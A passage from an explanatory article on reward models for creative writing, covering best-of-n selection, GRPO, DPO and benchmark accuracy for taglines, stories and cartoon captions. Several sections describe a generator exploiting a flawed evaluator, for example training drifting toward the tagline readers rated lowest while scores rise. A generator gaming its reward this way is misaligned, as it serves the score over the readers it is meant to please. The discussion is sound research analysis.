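Only the first source records what readers did, and it makes up about 6% of the total. Readership is also a loose measure of quality, since it depends on the title and on who shared the link. The two stories in such a pair weren't written from a common brief, so the team gave GPT-4o information about both and had it generate a premise that could have led to either.

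To make the damaged rewrites, the team told a model to spoil one thing at a time, such as a character's motives, the ending or the chain of cause and effect, while leaving the rest of the story readable. The two texts in each pair therefore differ in quality and little else. When the team replaced these pairs with ordinary machine-written ones, the evaluator's accuracy fell by about five points, more than when they replaced either of the next two largest sources.

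For the third source, the team first used the authors' own continuations as winners and machine continuations as losers. The evaluator trained on these pairs picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The team suspects the evaluator had learned to spot surface differences between human and machine prose instead of judging the story. They then had a model write both continuations, which removed most of those differences.

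The approach relies on assumptions about which text in each pair is better, and the team checked these on only 20 samples of the rewrites and 20 of the continuations. The team trained two small language models, of about 8 billion weights each, in a single pass through the pairs. Both models return one number per story.

### One score or several

A single score combines everything the raters cared about, using weights that nobody chose. Separate evaluators for wit, clarity and fit to the brand would let a client set the weights. But picking a tagline still requires one final ranking, so someone has to decide how much wit makes up for not following the brief.

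*RLMR*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives the example of a brief for an advertising slogan that must start with a given letter and have no more than 15 words. A slogan that follows the brief gets a writing score of 8.9 and one that doesn't gets 9.0, so the writing evaluator would choose the wrong one. The evaluator was built on Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its human labellers considered how well each text followed the brief, but only as one of several influences on a single verdict.

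This is why the team added its separate instruction check, which uses a checklist drawn from the brief. A slogan that is one word over the limit fails this check, even if it is otherwise good.

Averaging the two results would seem natural, but a well-written text that breaks the rules could still come out ahead. *RLMR* uses a penalty that adapts to the competition. In training, the generator writes several drafts for each brief, and the training program makes drafts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Every draft that fails the check loses just enough points to put even the best of the failures below the average by a fixed margin:

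penalty = (n × (best failing score + margin) − sum of all scores) ÷ (n − k)

Here n is the number of drafts and k is the number that fail. In the team's example, three drafts score 19 in total, the only failing draft scores 8, and the margin is 1. The penalty is (3 × 9 − 19) ÷ 2 = 4. This lowers the failing draft's score to 4 and the average to 5, so training now discourages that draft.

The team trained generators with each kind of reward on 8,739 writing tasks. For Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, the results were:

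| Reward used in training | Writing quality | Simple instructions followed | Complex instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 83.4% | 74.8% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 80.4% | 68.4% |
| Instruction check only | 5.73 | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| Writing score with penalty | 7.93 | 86.7% | 79.0% |

Training on the writing score alone made the generator worse at following instructions, partly because its texts grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens. The penalty gave the best results on writing quality and simple instructions, but training on the check alone did better on complex instructions.

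The penalty doesn't account for all of the improvement. The last version also skips groups of drafts that offer no useful contrast, such as those in which every draft breaks the rules. Without that filter, it scored 7.34 for writing quality, only slightly better than simple averaging.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave these quality scores, and the human evidence is harder to interpret. On 200 tasks, human judges preferred the penalty version to the writing-only version 45.5% of the time and to the averaging version 33.5% of the time, with ties counted separately. The 72.75% win rate in the abstract matches neither figure. The writing-only model's quality score also differs between the text and the table, at 6.35 in one and 7.05 in the other.

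### A bare number or a written verdict

Some evaluators write a critique before they judge. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese company Alibaba built for stories. The evaluator takes the character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of what should happen next and two possible continuations. It discusses qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional pull, then picks the better continuation.

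Professional screenwriters had judged more than 4,000 pairs for the project, but without giving reasons. The team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair and write an analysis. To guard against Gemini favouring whichever story came first, they showed it each pair in both orders, and kept the analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs passed, and the team first trained the evaluator to imitate the analyses of those pairs.

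The second stage used the remaining pairs, along with new pairs on which several language models agreed in both presentation orders. The evaluator wrote its own critiques and received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The team multiplied the reward by 1.5 for confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers, and halved it for confident correct answers, to concentrate training on what the evaluator hadn't learned. The reward in this stage depended only on the verdict, so a critique can sound sensible without being the real basis for the choice.

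The critique writer agreed with screenwriters on new pairs far more often than a Bradley–Terry evaluator built from the same language model. But the Bradley–Terry evaluator was a weak baseline, since it was right only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. The paper is also unclear about what the two evaluators were trained on. Its main text describes the screenwriters' judgements, but according to an appendix, the preference data for both came from language models.

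Comparing two stories doesn't give either one a score, which complicates training a generator. Li and colleagues pick one draft from each group at random as a reference. Every other draft gets +1 if the evaluator rates it above the reference and −1 if not. This method is crude. If D were the reference in the bookshop example and the evaluator's ratings matched readers' preferences, A, B and C would all get +1, and the generator would learn nothing about which was best.

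They took a large model already trained on stories and trained it further with these rewards. On 300 new prompts, human judges preferred its stories to those of the earlier version 72.4% of the time and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time. The most informative comparison was with a generator trained the same way but with the Bradley–Terry evaluator. Judges preferred the critique-trained generator's stories 62.7% of the time. This is some evidence for written critiques, but Raychev and colleagues mostly got better stories when they trained with judges that answered immediately, and neither study isolates the effect of the critique.

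*UniCreative* claims that writing critiques makes an evaluator harder to exploit, and that comparing texts directly reduces the usual bias towards longer ones. The starting model seems to matter more for an evaluator that writes critiques than it did for the caption evaluator. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* team failed to build one from an ordinary 70-billion-weight model, and succeeded only after switching to a model that already reasoned before answering.

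For taglines, the choice of evaluator may depend on how much computation each kind needs. An evaluator that returns a number can score 100 candidates by reading each one once. An evaluator that writes a critique comparing two taglines would have to write 4,950 critiques to cover every pair. A knockout tournament would need only 99, but one mistaken verdict can eliminate the best tagline.

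## Using the score to pick or to train

The simplest way to use an evaluator that returns a number is to have the generator write many taglines and keep the one with the highest score. This is *best-of-n selection*, where n is the number of candidates. It is practical because the evaluator can score 100 taglines in moments, and it leaves the generator unchanged. The alternative is to train the generator to write high-scoring taglines at the first attempt. Training takes a lot of computation once, whereas selection needs some extra for every brief. Training can also change the output far more than selection can, for better or worse.

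### Writing many and keeping one

The bookshop owner used best-of-n selection with n = 4. This method requires generating and scoring n texts per brief. That is easy for taglines, since 100 lines of ten tokens each come to about 750 words, but 100 candidates for a 1,400-token story would together be as long as a novel.

Selection changes which texts the owner is likely to see. Suppose the generator can write only lines A to D, each with a probability of 25%, and may repeat itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability that selection returns a particular text:

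P(text chosen) = F^n − G^n

F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a given text, and G is the chance that it scores lower. Line D has the top score, so F is 1 and G is 0.75. Picking the highest-scoring of four draws returns D with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The probabilities for A, B and C are 25%, 6% and 0.4%.

The *KL divergence* is the usual measure of how far selection has moved the output. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between each text's new and old probability (new divided by old) over the texts that selection returns. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

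If the generator never writes the same text twice, this distance depends only on n. Give every possible text a percentile, u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has a probability density of n × u^(n−1). That density is also the ratio of new to old probability, so its average logarithm is the distance. The average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n, which gives:

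distance = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 for four candidates and 1.84 for sixteen. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. For the generator with only four lines, the true distances are 0.59 and 1.33, and the distance cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, however many candidates are drawn. The formula is nearly exact when every text is improbable. If the most likely tagline has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the error for sixteen candidates is below 0.05.

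Selection also limits how far the output can shift, because picking from n candidates can't make any text more than n times as likely as before. Suppose the generator writes a ridiculous tagline once in 1,000 attempts, and the evaluator scores it above the alternatives. With sixteen candidates, that line is picked about 1.6% of the time. Moving the output by a distance of 10 would take about 60,000 candidates per brief.

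### How much selection can gain

The benefit depends on how closely the evaluator's score follows true quality, which here means the average rating from a very large panel of readers. If we measure both in standard deviations from the generator's average, and they are jointly normal with correlation r, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of r × s. For example, if r is 0.5, a score 2 standard deviations above average predicts quality 1 standard deviation above average.

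Best-of-n selection keeps the candidate with the highest score, so the expected gain is:

expected gain in quality = r × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

| Candidates | Distance moved (upper bound) | Highest possible win rate against a single draw, by score | Expected top score | Expected gain in quality if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.51 |
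| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 2.51 | 1.25 |

If a generator's tagline ratings typically vary by 0.7 points around their average, choosing from four taglines raises the expected rating by about 0.36 points and choosing from sixteen raises it by about 0.62.

The win rates in the table come from a bound of n/(n + 1) that Beirami and colleagues prove. They count a win whenever the evaluator scores the selected text higher, so they don't measure whether readers prefer it. A 94% win rate by the evaluator's own score mostly reflects the number of candidates, n. With r = 0.5, the selected line is truly better than a random one only about 65% of the time for four candidates and 74% for sixteen.

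Each extra candidate adds less to the gain, but the gain is proportional to r, so an evaluator with a correlation of 0.25 needs more than 30 candidates to match one with 0.5 choosing from four. Under the same normal assumption, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to ranking 67% of pairs correctly. The 78% that Fein and colleagues reported for stories would correspond to a correlation of about 0.77.

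The assumption is most doubtful at the top of the range, where it implies that a very high score is as trustworthy as a moderate one. Line D suggests this may be false. The formula also requires candidates that differ. If the generator writes the same tagline sixteen times, even a perfect evaluator can't improve the result.

### A joke contest

Repetition is a problem in comedy. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, cite an earlier test where over 90% of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes were repeats of the same 25. They entered their own system in a contest where people compared jokes from competing programs. Each joke had to respond to a news headline or include certain words, so entrants couldn't rely on stock jokes.

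The system wrote 50 candidate jokes for each brief. It asked three language models for associations first and then jokes, and prompted them for less probable answers. Code then discarded jokes that broke the length or keyword rules and kept only one from each group of near-duplicates.

The evaluator was trained on 2,543 comparisons of one-line jokes, excluding those where the voter called both jokes good or both bad. For each training pair, a language model described seven to ten differences between the two jokes. The team grouped these descriptions into 17 features, including dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay. To judge a new pair, a language model identifies which joke shows more of each feature, and a simple regression turns the answers into a preference. The system compares only some of the 1,225 possible pairs and works out the ranking from those.

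The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. This supports writing many candidates and choosing among them, but the team didn't enter a version that chose at random, so we don't know how much the evaluator contributed. Its contribution is even harder to judge in Chinese and Spanish, because the system used the same 17 features there and jokes may not work the same way in those languages. Strong candidates could explain much of the result. The evaluator is also sensitive to its audience, since its accuracy fell from 77% on comparisons from its own voters to 61% on jokes rated by Reddit users.

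### Training the generator on the score

In *reinforcement learning*, the score becomes a reward, and a training program adjusts the generator's weights so that its texts earn more of it. A penalty discourages the generator from drifting too far from the model it started as. The objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × KL divergence from the original generator

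The number β sets the price of moving. Beirami and colleagues give the known solution:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 100%. For the generator that knows only four lines, the ideal outcomes are:

| Line | Readers' mean rating | Evaluator's score | Original probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
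|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 1.2 | 25% | 29% | 5% |
| B | 3.6 | 0.9 | 25% | 21% | 0.2% |
| C | 3.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| D | 2.1 | 1.5 | 25% | 39% | 95% |

With β = 1, the generator favours D, and the readers' expected rating drops from 3.4 to 3.1. With β = 0.1, it writes D almost every time, and the rating drops to 2.2. Adding a constant to every score for the brief would change nothing, as with the Bradley–Terry loss.

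Reinforcement learning can make a rare line common, whereas selection can only pick from the lines the generator has already written. Suppose the ridiculous tagline, which the generator writes once in 1,000 attempts, scores 2 points more than every other line. With β = 0.1, its probability is multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million, before rescaling. The ideal trained generator would write it almost every time.

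For modest changes, though, selection does nearly as well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best possible generator at a distance of 0.64 from the original scores 1.13 standard deviations higher on average, and best-of-four selection scores 1.03 higher. At a distance of 1.84, the best possible generator gains 1.92 and selection gains 1.77. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n matched or beat reinforcement learning at the same distance.

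Developers can also combine the two methods by selecting the best candidates and training the generator to imitate them. Meta used best-of-n this way for its Llama 2 models. After training, the generator keeps some of the benefit of selection without writing n candidates for every brief.

### One update, step by step

A real generator can write too many taglines for anyone to calculate the ideal probabilities, so training approaches them through many small updates. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) describe a common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*. They used it to train a model that picks captions, but the same steps apply to a model that writes taglines.

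The generator first writes a group of drafts for one brief. Suppose these are the bookshop's four lines, with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 1.5. The program converts each score into an *advantage*, which measures how the draft did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average is 0.975 and the standard deviation 0.44. D gets an advantage of +1.18, A +0.51, B −0.17 and C −1.52.

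The program then changes the generator's weights to make the tokens in D and A more likely and those in B and C less likely. Every token in a draft gets the same advantage, so D's exclamation marks and the word "books" both become more likely, whichever of them raised the score. Over thousands of drafts, the effects on tokens that just happened to be in high-scoring lines should roughly cancel out, leaving whatever the evaluator consistently rewards.

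Next, the program limits how much one group can change the model. For each token, it divides the new probability by the old one and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Once the ratio has moved by more than a chosen margin in the encouraged direction, the program gives no further credit. Suppose the margin is 20% and "Incredible" had a 5% chance of following "Books!". Raising that chance earns credit from this batch only up to 6%.

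The limit applies only to how far each update moves the generator from its state just before that update, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The separate KL penalty grows as the generator drifts from the original model. Finally, the updated generator writes new drafts, the evaluator scores them, and the process repeats.

In this example, the update pushes the generator towards the line readers like least and away from C, one of the two they like best. Nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake, because the average score would rise as intended.

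Vural and colleagues removed the KL penalty and report that their model reasoned more coherently without it. This was safer for them than it would be for the bookshop, because their model was choosing between existing captions and its main reward came from checking its answer against the crowd's. It earned extra rewards for style and for attention to the picture only when that answer was correct. A tagline has no correct answer to check, so dropping the penalty would leave the evaluator as the only control.

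### Training without an evaluator

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the generator on the raters' choices and skips the evaluator. It uses the solution above in reverse. If a generator's ideal probabilities depend on the scores, then its probabilities also reveal what the scores must have been:

score = β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability) + a constant for the brief

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula removes the constant, and the loss for each pair becomes:

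loss = −ln [1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (change for winner − change for loser)))]

Each "change" is the logarithm of a text's new probability divided by its original one. Training lowers the loss by making the winner more likely relative to the loser. If A beat D and training has doubled A's probability and halved D's, the implied chance that readers prefer A is 80% with β = 1 but only 53% with β = 0.1, so at the lower β training would keep raising A's probability relative to D's.

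DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning because the generator doesn't have to write anything during training and there is no separate evaluator to build or exploit. But DPO learns only from texts somebody has already rated. If the generator develops a new bad habit, such as starting every tagline with "Because", no rating in the data can correct it. Reinforcement learning scores the new texts that show the habit, but only as well as the evaluator can judge them.

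*HumorGen* (2026) takes a middle course for jokes. It argues that preference training for comedy can be unstable and expensive when it relies on fresh drafts or on pairs, so it keeps GRPO's comparison within a group but draws the group from a fixed collection of varied candidates. The generator doesn't have to keep writing new drafts during training, but the evaluator can't score what the generator starts to write later.

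### The caption experiment of 2024

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on *New Yorker* cartoons, using Mistral-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, to generate captions. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both used scores from a single reward model trained on the contest's ratings, while DPO used the caption preferences directly. The researchers tested the methods on 91 cartoons kept out of training.

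GPT-4 models compared groups of generated captions with groups of human captions from the middle of the contest's rankings. In the overall comparison, the judge decided which group was funnier as a whole. A 50% win rate would mean the generator matched the median contestants.

| Method | Overall win rate against median human captions |
|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 25.8% |
| Best-of-n selection | 35.7% |
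| Reinforcement learning | 24.7% |
| DPO | 31.3% |

No method came close to 50%. Selection did best, and reinforcement learning scored about one cartoon lower than the untrained model. With only 91 cartoons, selection's lead over the untrained model is roughly one and a half to two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The second comparison used only the funniest caption from each group. DPO scored highest at 30.2%, while best-of-n selection fell to 10.4%. The difference of almost 20 points is too large for the small number of cartoons to explain.

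The result is also strange, because selection should help with both questions. Suppose an evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 fills a group of ten by choosing each caption from sixteen candidates. If the ten winners are all different, the best of them should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the generator's average, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten unselected captions. But if the evaluator keeps choosing versions of one joke, the group has one chance of being very funny instead of ten, and its best caption is only about 0.9 above average. Such a group could be good overall without containing a standout caption. This is a possible explanation, but the win rates can't confirm it.

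The researchers attribute the weak training results to Mistral-7B, the generator, drifting towards captions unlike the human ones the evaluator was trained on, which makes the evaluator's scores unreliable. Selection doesn't cause this drift, though Mistral's captions may differ from the human ones even before training. DPO trains on the contest's own captions, which may have helped it produce a better single joke.

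The experiment's main weakness is its reliance on model judges. They may rate captions differently from the voters, and may favour or penalise machine-written text. Random errors would pull every win rate towards 50%, so they can't explain a figure as low as 10.4%, but judges that consistently marked down some feature of the selected captions could produce it. A magazine would need to know whether people would have disliked that feature too, and model judges can't show that.

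The experiment shows that an evaluator built from an enormous collection of ratings can still fail to make a generator funnier. It doesn't settle which method is best in general, because it tested only one small generator and one reward model, both far behind the systems of 2026.

### Caption generators since then

Later caption generators have made large apparent gains without reward training. In *On the Wings of Imagination*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide the work among three prompted roles. The first describes the cartoon and looks for a clash between what is normal and what is happening. The second builds chains of associations and adds words from a database of jokes. The third writes the caption. For a cartoon of an office meeting with gigantic coffee cups, the chain runs from coffee to milk to cow, and the caption is "HR says we can expense a cow now".

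With GPT-4o as the language model, a single caption beat one of the contest's top ten human captions 66.4% of the time, as judged by GPT-5. Against captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009, the figure was 76.3%. When five captions were generated, at least one beat a top-ten human caption 89.2% of the time. If GPT-5's judgments were the standard, a perfect selector choosing among five captions would therefore raise the win rate against the top ten from 66.4% to roughly 89.2%.

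Much of the improvement came from understanding the picture. Given the image alone, GPT-4o won 20.2% of comparisons with the top ten. A written description of the situation raised this to 50.6%, and adding the clashes raised it to 57.4%. The rest came from the associations and retrieved jokes. A developer whose generator misreads the cartoon may gain more from a better description than from a better reward.

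These win rates are hard to reconcile with the earlier human evidence. The former *New Yorker* cartoon editor hardly ever preferred captions by Claude 3 Opus, a model about as old as GPT-4o, to the top human ones. The prompting methods differ and he judged groups of captions, but the use of GPT-5 as the judge probably explains much of the gap. Shang and colleagues first tested GPT-5 against the contest's voters, and it agreed with them on 73.5% of caption pairs. But those pairs contained only human captions, so the test couldn't detect a preference for machine writing.

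They also asked 20 people to rate captions from seven automated methods for funniness. Their method scored highest on both sets of cartoons, averaging 3.54 out of 5 on one (next best 3.16) and 3.31 on the other (next best 2.56). This is good evidence that their method beats the other prompting methods. The raters saw no human captions, so their ratings can't support the claim about the contest's top ten.

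Studies of other kinds of caption suggest that a writer can produce better captions on average without producing the best ones. eWeek's *Who is Funnier, Humans or AI?* (2025) reports on a study by researchers at KTH in Sweden and LMU Munich and TU Darmstadt in Germany. Meme captions that AI wrote alone were funnier, more creative and more shareable on average than those people wrote alone, but people wrote the very best ones. *Hybrid humor* (Sariel, Akleman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on cartoons from IEEE's *Computer* magazine. The model's captions occasionally improved on the original joke, and the paper recommends using AI to suggest options while the cartoonist makes the final choice.

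Evaluators have improved as well. The caption-ranking model that Zhou and colleagues built in 2025 did only slightly worse than Robert Mankoff, the contest's creator, and the largest model from Vural and colleagues picks the crowd's favourite of two captions 76.1% of the time. Either would select more accurately than many earlier models. Their tests used captions from the contest, though, and a generator in training would soon produce text unlike those captions.

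## How often evaluators agree with readers

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of text pairs in which an evaluator gives the higher score to the text that human raters preferred. Random guessing would get about 50%. The bookshop's evaluator got one pair out of five right, an accuracy of 20%. Published accuracies for creative writing range from below 50% to above 80%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers built their tests.

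### The ceiling set by disagreement

The earlier estimate was that disagreement among general readers limits an evaluator to about 64% agreement with individual readers, but the limit on accuracy depends on whose answer counts as correct. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of readers prefer one text, and the evaluator always picks it. Its accuracy is 70% when measured against one randomly chosen reader per pair, and about 98% when measured against the majority of a panel of 25. The evaluator is the same, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people judged each pair.

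Tests that use votes or average ratings therefore have a higher ceiling, but it is still below 100% because a vote count can put two similar texts in the wrong order.

### Votes on Reddit stories

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write stories in response to a short premise. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and paired those written for the same premise. In each pair, the less popular story had at most three-quarters as many upvotes as the more popular one. The more popular story also had to be the newer of the two, so that its lead couldn't be due to having had more time to collect votes.

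In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time, so a rule that always picked the longer story would have looked like a fairly good evaluator. The team therefore discarded pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later.

The evaluator that agreed with 78% of the votes is a Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on the forum's own votes to output a number. A Llama model of the same size scored 58% when the team prompted it to judge without this training, so the training added about 20 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best prompted judge at 73%, and several other large models scored about 70%.

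Careful pairing mattered more than the amount of data. A smaller evaluator trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction levelled off at 70% agreement, and its scores strongly favoured longer stories. Another, trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times, levelled off at 65%. Both did worse than the same model trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs.

The labels have weaknesses that filtering can't remove. A text with fourteen votes counts as the winner over one with ten. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on the author's reputation and on what else is happening in the forum. But when they read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had a twist or clever wordplay, while many losers were dry or confusing. A simple model using only 32 automatically extracted features, such as a protagonist's inner thoughts or witty dialogue, predicted the winner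 in 61% of pairs. The votes seem to reflect the writing, though an evaluator could get part of the way to 78% by checking for a short list of things this forum likes.

Researchers still use the LitBench test pairs. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of evaluators that learn from human critiques, shows its models each pair in both orders and averages the results. This precaution is unnecessary for an evaluator that scores each story separately.

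### From Reddit to new stories

To improve a generator, a developer needs an evaluator that can judge the generator's own stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and scored them with their best evaluator. They then asked 46 crowd workers in Britain and the United States to compare the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair.

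The workers chose the high-scoring story 56.4% of the time. The team takes this as confirmation that the evaluator works on new stories, and the 2025 version of the paper adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on them. The true rate is probably above 50%. If all the judgements were independent, 56.4% would be two to three standard errors above 50%, but they cover only 40 pairs, so the margin is less certain.

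The result is also weak for such an easy comparison. Workers chose between the stories the evaluator ranked highest and lowest out of 64, yet they preferred the lowest-ranked story nearly 44% of the time.

The evaluator did even worse on the writing-quality tests that Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled, which consist largely of machine-written text and edited drafts. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67% on the five sets and was 52% across all 4,736 pairs.

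### Pairs without the easy clues

General-purpose reward models can score well by spotting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, to test how well they do without that help. Twenty language models wrote the texts for briefs in 51 categories, including slogans and taglines. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the brief.

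Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative. The team kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least one point and two of three annotators preferred the same text. The second condition excludes little beyond ties, because if three people each prefer one of two texts, at least two of them must agree.

The team also rejected pairs with large differences in length, but winning English texts still average 1,450 words and losing ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790.

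| Kind of model | Models tested | Mean accuracy | Range in English | Range in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with a numerical output | 4 | 52.7% | 47–63% | 51–56% |
| Prompted judges | 14 | 53.9% | 46–69% | 42–63% |
| Evaluators that reason in writing | 3 | about 65% | 57–82% | 50–73% |

The 81.8% that the paper's abstract reports for evaluators that reason in writing comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs alone. Another model of the same size from the same series also reasons before it answers, but it scored 56.8% on those pairs. OpenAI's o3, a prompted judge that reasons at length, scored 48.1%. One strong result among three models can't establish the paper's conclusion that judging creative quality may require written reasoning.

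None of the four evaluators with a numerical output had learned from ratings of creative writing in particular, and one of them is a specialist in mathematics. Their average of 52.7% shows that borrowed reward models do badly at this job. It doesn't show that a numerical output is the wrong design. (There may also be a mistake in the results. Two of the four models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is very unlikely for different models.)

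Accuracy also varied by genre. The mathematics model ranged from 18.2% on Chinese poetry to 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, and another evaluator scored 81.8% on Chinese poetry. Chinese poetry seems to contain only eleven pairs, because nearly all its scores are multiples of 1/11. The mathematics model got two right and the other evaluator got nine. A model that guessed would get two or fewer, or nine or more, right about 7% of the time, so if all 21 models guessed, one or two should score that low or high by luck. The paper instead treats such swings as a sign that the models have learned brittle rules for each genre.

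Results in other genres are harder to dismiss. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. On Chinese promotional writing, which had over 100 pairs, all 14 scored below 50%, averaging about 38%. These judges seem to share preferences that conflict with the annotators'.

In English, the same judges averaged about 60% on promotional writing, and the four numerical evaluators averaged 56%. Promotional writing is the closest genre to taglines in any of these tests, but it isn't very close because it also includes speeches, blog posts, product reviews and debate scripts.

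### Picking the best of four

Each of the 1,133 items in the *StoryAlign* benchmark contains four stories for one premise. The evaluator must pick the best, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. In 509 items, a person wrote the best story and language models wrote the other three. In the remaining 624, models wrote all four.

If a model's scores for the best stories and for the others follow normal distributions with the same spread, picking the best of four stories half the time corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 72%.

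| Model | Best of four picked | Rough pairwise equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, the best existing trained evaluator | 49.7% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, the best prompted judge | 66.3% | 83% |
| StoryReward-Qwen, trained for this task | 75.0% | 88% |

The starting model mattered a lot. The team's other evaluator, built on a Llama model and trained on the same pairs, reached only 61.4%. Chakrabarty and colleagues' evaluator, trained on professional writers' edits, scored 24.0%, no better than guessing, although it had scored 74.3% on its own benchmark.

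Some of the answers come partly from language models. For 394 of the items in which models wrote every story, four other language models had largely agreed on a ranking. The team asked annotators to confirm the models' combined verdict and kept it if an annotator couldn't decide. This probably makes those items easier for any evaluator that judges as those models do. In the team's trial, a scoring method that prompts a language model picked the official answer in 94% of the items with only machine-written stories and in 54% of those with a human winner.

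A smaller experiment relied on human rankings alone. A Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked each set. The team then compared StoryReward's pick from each set with a rival evaluator's pick. The annotators had ranked StoryReward's pick lower in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence for a developer than the 75% figure, because a developer would need the evaluator to choose among one generator's drafts.

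### Captions with wide and narrow gaps

The study of *New Yorker* captions by Zhou and colleagues is the most useful for understanding why accuracies differ, because they tested the same model on pairs at two levels of difficulty. They trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons. Half of the training pairs were wide-gap (captions ranked 1 to 10 against those ranked 1,000 to 1,009), and half were narrow-gap (30 to 39 against 300 to 309). Earlier researchers had reached about 67% accuracy on the wide-gap pairs with prompted models.

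| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, trained on voters' preferences | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| The same, with written explanations of the jokes | 82.4% | 63.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the voters' preferences. The explanations that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote for each caption added about three points. Nearly a quarter of the cartoon descriptions contained errors, and correcting them added about one point.

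Telling the model whose taste to imitate helped very little. The team tried nine prompts, including one that had GPT-4o imagine being a lawyer who grew up with *The New Yorker* and another that told it to act as Robert Mankoff, the contest's creator. On a sample of 200 wide-gap pairs, the best prompt gained three points, which could be luck, and the Mankoff prompt gained nothing.

The trained model did slightly better than the average of five human experts on both kinds of pair, but the experts' accuracy isn't an upper limit. In a third of the narrow-gap pairs, most of the experts preferred the caption that voters had ranked lower. Two experts also agreed with each other 68% of the time, while an expert agreed with the voters only 62% of the time. Some of the experts' disagreements with the voters must therefore reflect opinions the experts share, or errors in the contest's ranking. An evaluator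 trained on the votes can learn the voters' taste and do better than the experts, but it can't predict the errors.

### Why the figures differ so widely

| Evaluator and test | Gap between the two texts | What the evaluator learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption model, wide gap | About 1,000 ranks | Votes in the same contest | 82.4% |
| Caption model, narrow gap | About 270 ranks | Votes in the same contest | 63.2% |
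| LitBench evaluator on LitBench | Loser has at most 75% of winner's votes | Votes in the same forum | 78% |
| LitBench evaluator on other writing-quality tests | Varies | Votes on Reddit stories | 52% |
| Numerical evaluators on WritingPreferenceBench | At least one point on a scale of 0 to 3 | Preferences from other tasks | 52.7% |

The captions give the clearest evidence about the gap, because accuracy fell by 19 points even though the model and the contest stayed the same. A developer can raise a published accuracy figure substantially just by leaving out close comparisons.

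In LitBench, always picking the longer story would have agreed with readers 65% of the time before the length correction and about 50% after it. The effect of fluency is harder to isolate, but in *StoryAlign* most existing evaluators scored higher on items decided mainly by fluency than on those decided by creativity. This fits the idea that they are better at noticing smooth prose than good ideas.

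Training and testing on the same community may matter most. The LitBench evaluator scored 26 points lower outside Reddit, and the one trained on professional edits did no better than guessing on the *StoryAlign* stories. The kind of text and its writers also differed in these comparisons, so the community's taste isn't the only possible cause. The cause hardly matters for a bookshop, because its taglines would differ from Reddit stories in all of these ways.

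### Do the two benchmarks contradict each other?

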